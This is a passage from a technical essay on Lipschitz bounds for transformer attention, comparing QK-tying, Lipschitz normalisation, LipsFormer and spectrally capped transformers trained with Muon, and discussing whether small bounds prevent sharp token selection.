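where φ(x) = x exp(x + 1), W_O is the output matrix, V_h is the freely learned part of head h's value matrix, and the sum runs over the heads. Luo and colleagues point out that this bound depends on the sequence length but not on the size of the input. The bracketed factor is 18.7 for 1,000 tokens and 42.9 for a million, so the whole bound grows roughly like √n log n. The weights remain free, and larger ones raise the bound.

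Tying Q and K restricts what a head can select. A token's logit with itself is zero and its other logits are zero or negative, so no other token can receive more than half the weight. A head can still strongly favour one other token over the rest, but it always gives the token's own value at least as much weight.

### Normalising the scores by the longest vectors

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, keep the dot product but divide every score by

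max(uv, uw, vw).

Here u is the Frobenius norm of all the queries together, v is the length of the longest key and w is the length of the longest value. Including w fixes the problem that QK-norm leaves, because spreading the values apart now also shrinks the logits.

If the normalised scores and their derivatives satisfy conditions with a common limit α, a layer with m outputs and n inputs has constant at most

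e^α √(m/n) + α√8.

For equal numbers of inputs and outputs and α = 1, this is 5.5. The limit α sets the trade-off between sharpness and steepness. With α = 0, attention is uniform. Dasoulas and colleagues recommend α = 1 as a compromise that still allows fairly peaked weights. For example, if a graph node has ten neighbours and the logits lie between −1 and 1, one neighbour can get up to 45% of the weight.

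In a transformer, the same rule is much more restrictive because u grows with the number of queries. If 1,000 queries have equal lengths, no normalised logit can exceed 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, so every attention weight lies within 7% of 1/1,000. The method suits the graph networks it was designed for, whose layers each have only a few learned query vectors. Dasoulas and colleagues found that it substantially improved graph networks with 10 to 30 layers.

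### LipsFormer

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced four parts of a vision transformer:

- **Attention.** Queries, keys and values are each divided by √(‖·‖² + ε). A factor τ multiplies the dot products and a factor ν the output, so logits lie between −τ and τ.
- **Normalisation.** CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and multiplies by d/(d − 1), without dividing by the standard deviation. At width 768 its constant is 1.001, but it doesn't limit token length.
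- **Residual connections.** Each block computes x + αf(x), with α starting at 0.1 or 0.2. For 24 blocks whose f has constant 1, the product bound at α = 0.1 is 9.8 instead of 17 million.
- **Initial weights.** Spectral initialisation sets the spectral norm of each weight matrix at the start.

For one attention head and n tokens, Qi and colleagues prove the Euclidean bound

(2ν/√ε) · [n(n − 1)τ‖K‖ + (n − 1)τ‖Q‖ + n‖V‖].

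The bound is finite, but with n = 128 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight norms of 1, it is about 390 million. Most of this comes from the factors n² and 1/√ε, the latter being the steepness of normalisation at zero.

The small bound for the whole network holds only at initialisation, because training can enlarge the weights and the learned factors. Qi and colleagues note that one could constrain these factors throughout training. A LipsFormer version of the small image model Swin reached 82.7% on ImageNet without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. This is evidence that the early stage of training is easier, but it doesn't show that the trained model has a low Lipschitz constant.

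Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets ε to zero, which may leave attention without a finite bound. They trained their own version on web text with ε = 10⁻⁶ and calculated a final bound of about 10¹³⁰. The theorem defines n as the number of tokens, but they used the head dimension, 128, instead. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the correct value would increase the bound by a factor of about 10²² over 12 attention layers.

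### Transformers with bounds enforced throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues wanted a bound that also holds after training, so they adapted a proof by Large and colleagues. The proof shows that attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the logits are dot products divided by dₖ instead of √dₖ and the inputs have length 1, where length means the largest root mean square of any token's vector.

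The dot product of two vectors with dₖ entries is at most dₖ times the product of their root mean squares. If every query and key has root mean square at most 1, every logit therefore lies between −1 and 1. Changing the queries by Δq and the keys by Δk, in the same norm, moves each logit by at most Δq + Δk to first order. The absolute changes in a query's attention weights then also add up to at most Δq + Δk, by the same argument as Ataei's range bound. If the values have root mean square at most 1 and change by Δv, the output moves by at most

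Δq + Δk + Δv.

Queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens, so a change to one token counts three times. Dividing the layer's output by 3 brings its Lipschitz constant back to 1. For input vectors with larger norms, Δq + Δk + Δv is multiplied by the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), in the same norm as before.

Newhouse and colleagues make each of the N residual steps a weighted average, (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant 1, so does the step, and the bound no longer grows with depth. They use no LayerNorm, QK-norm or soft-capping, and they divide the activation function GeLU by its maximum slope, 1.1289.

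Capping the norm of every weight matrix after each training step keeps the weights small. The Muon optimiser makes this easier because the norm of its update is at most the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after a step, so it can never grow beyond 1/λ. Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix when its norm is too large. A new method, the spectral soft cap, applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once, using only matrix multiplications. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 hardly changes.

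The main experiment trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. The baseline is a version of GPT-2 that volunteers have tuned to train as fast as possible.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer version | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
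| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline required both the very large bound and four times as much training data. The caps helped stability, because the same architecture diverged without them.

The bound of 10 is slightly too low. The published formula for feedforward blocks divides by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GeLU already has Lipschitz constant 1. The approximate spectral normalisation also let weight norms exceed their cap by about 10%. Neither error matters much for the comparison with 10²⁶⁴.

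### Where the bound of 10²⁶⁴ comes from

Most of the bound's exponent comes from assuming that tokens grow as fast as possible in every layer. With all weight norms at 16, an attention step can multiply the largest token root mean square by 4.5, and a feedforward step can multiply it by 10.4. After 12 of each, the bound on the root mean square is 10²⁰, but the largest single entry on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

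The constant of each attention layer contains the square of this length, because one factor comes from the values and the other from the queries or keys. With weight norms of 16, the published formulas give a total of about 10²⁷⁴, close to the reported bound. The assumed growth of the tokens accounts for about 220 of those 274 powers of ten.

If the bound assumed a root mean square of 160 in every layer instead of this growth, it would still be about 10¹⁰⁶. It would hold only for inputs that keep the tokens this short, and the product rule would still make it loose. The small activations therefore show that much of the original bound is slack, but not that the model's true constant is small.

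### Does a small constant rule out sharp selection?

A layer with a low Lipschitz constant can still treat two inputs very differently if they are far apart. Suppose 1,000 tokens of length R are at right angles to each other, and A is a scaled orthogonal matrix that matches each token to one target. The target's logit is then a = ‖A‖R² and the others are zero, so the target gets 90% of the weight when a = 9.1. If the value matrix has norm 1, the layer's constant, measured by the largest change in a single token, is at most 1 + 2a, or about 19. For a million tokens, this bound would be about 33. Tokens at right angles need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, so real models need smaller angles and larger logits.

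A network with twelve such attention layers can also have a moderate Lipschitz bound. For 1,000 tokens that stay within R, the product rule gives a bound of about 900 if the network has feedforward blocks with Lipschitz constant 1 and 24 residual steps of the kind Newhouse and colleagues use. Sharp selection among well-separated tokens therefore doesn't require a bound anywhere near 10²⁶⁴. This calculation doesn't establish whether training can find an accurate language model with a bound this moderate.

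A large logit margin also keeps the selection stable. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that with a margin Δ, the top key stays the same as long as the query moves by less than Δ√dₖ/(2k), where k is the length of the longest key. With a margin of 8, dₖ = 64 and keys of length 8, the query can move by any distance less than 4 in any direction without changing the top key.

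However, if the queries and keys of the model with a bound of 10 satisfy the theorem's condition, its logits span a range of at most 2. By the dispersion lemma of Veličković and colleagues, no token can then receive more than e²/n of the weight, which is 0.7% for 1,000 tokens. Heads limited in this way can only average over many tokens, so a language model built from them can't look up a single word in a long context.

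This probably explains part of the drop from 39.4% to 21.2%, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other restrictions, because the same caps also limit the feedforward blocks and a fixed scale limits the final word scores. Newhouse and colleagues treat the scale of the attention logits as a separate setting, so one could raise it while keeping the other caps. If accuracy recovered, the lack of sharp attention would be the main cause.

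On an easier task, a very small bound did little harm. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's plays character by character with a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard baseline. The baseline was larger and trained for longer, but may not have been well tuned. Relaxing the bound to 6 lowered the best loss to 1.20. This result doesn't carry over to web text, possibly because predicting the next character rarely requires picking one item out of a long context.

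The two explanations are compatible. The bound of 10²⁶⁴ is far above what sharp selection needs, while the architecture with a bound of 10 allows almost no sharp selection. Running the power method on the trained models would show how steep they are on real text, and a search for steep inputs would raise the lower bound on their true constants. Without such measurements, the factor of 10²⁶³ between the two bounds doesn't show how much steeper a model must be to gain 18 percentage points of accuracy.
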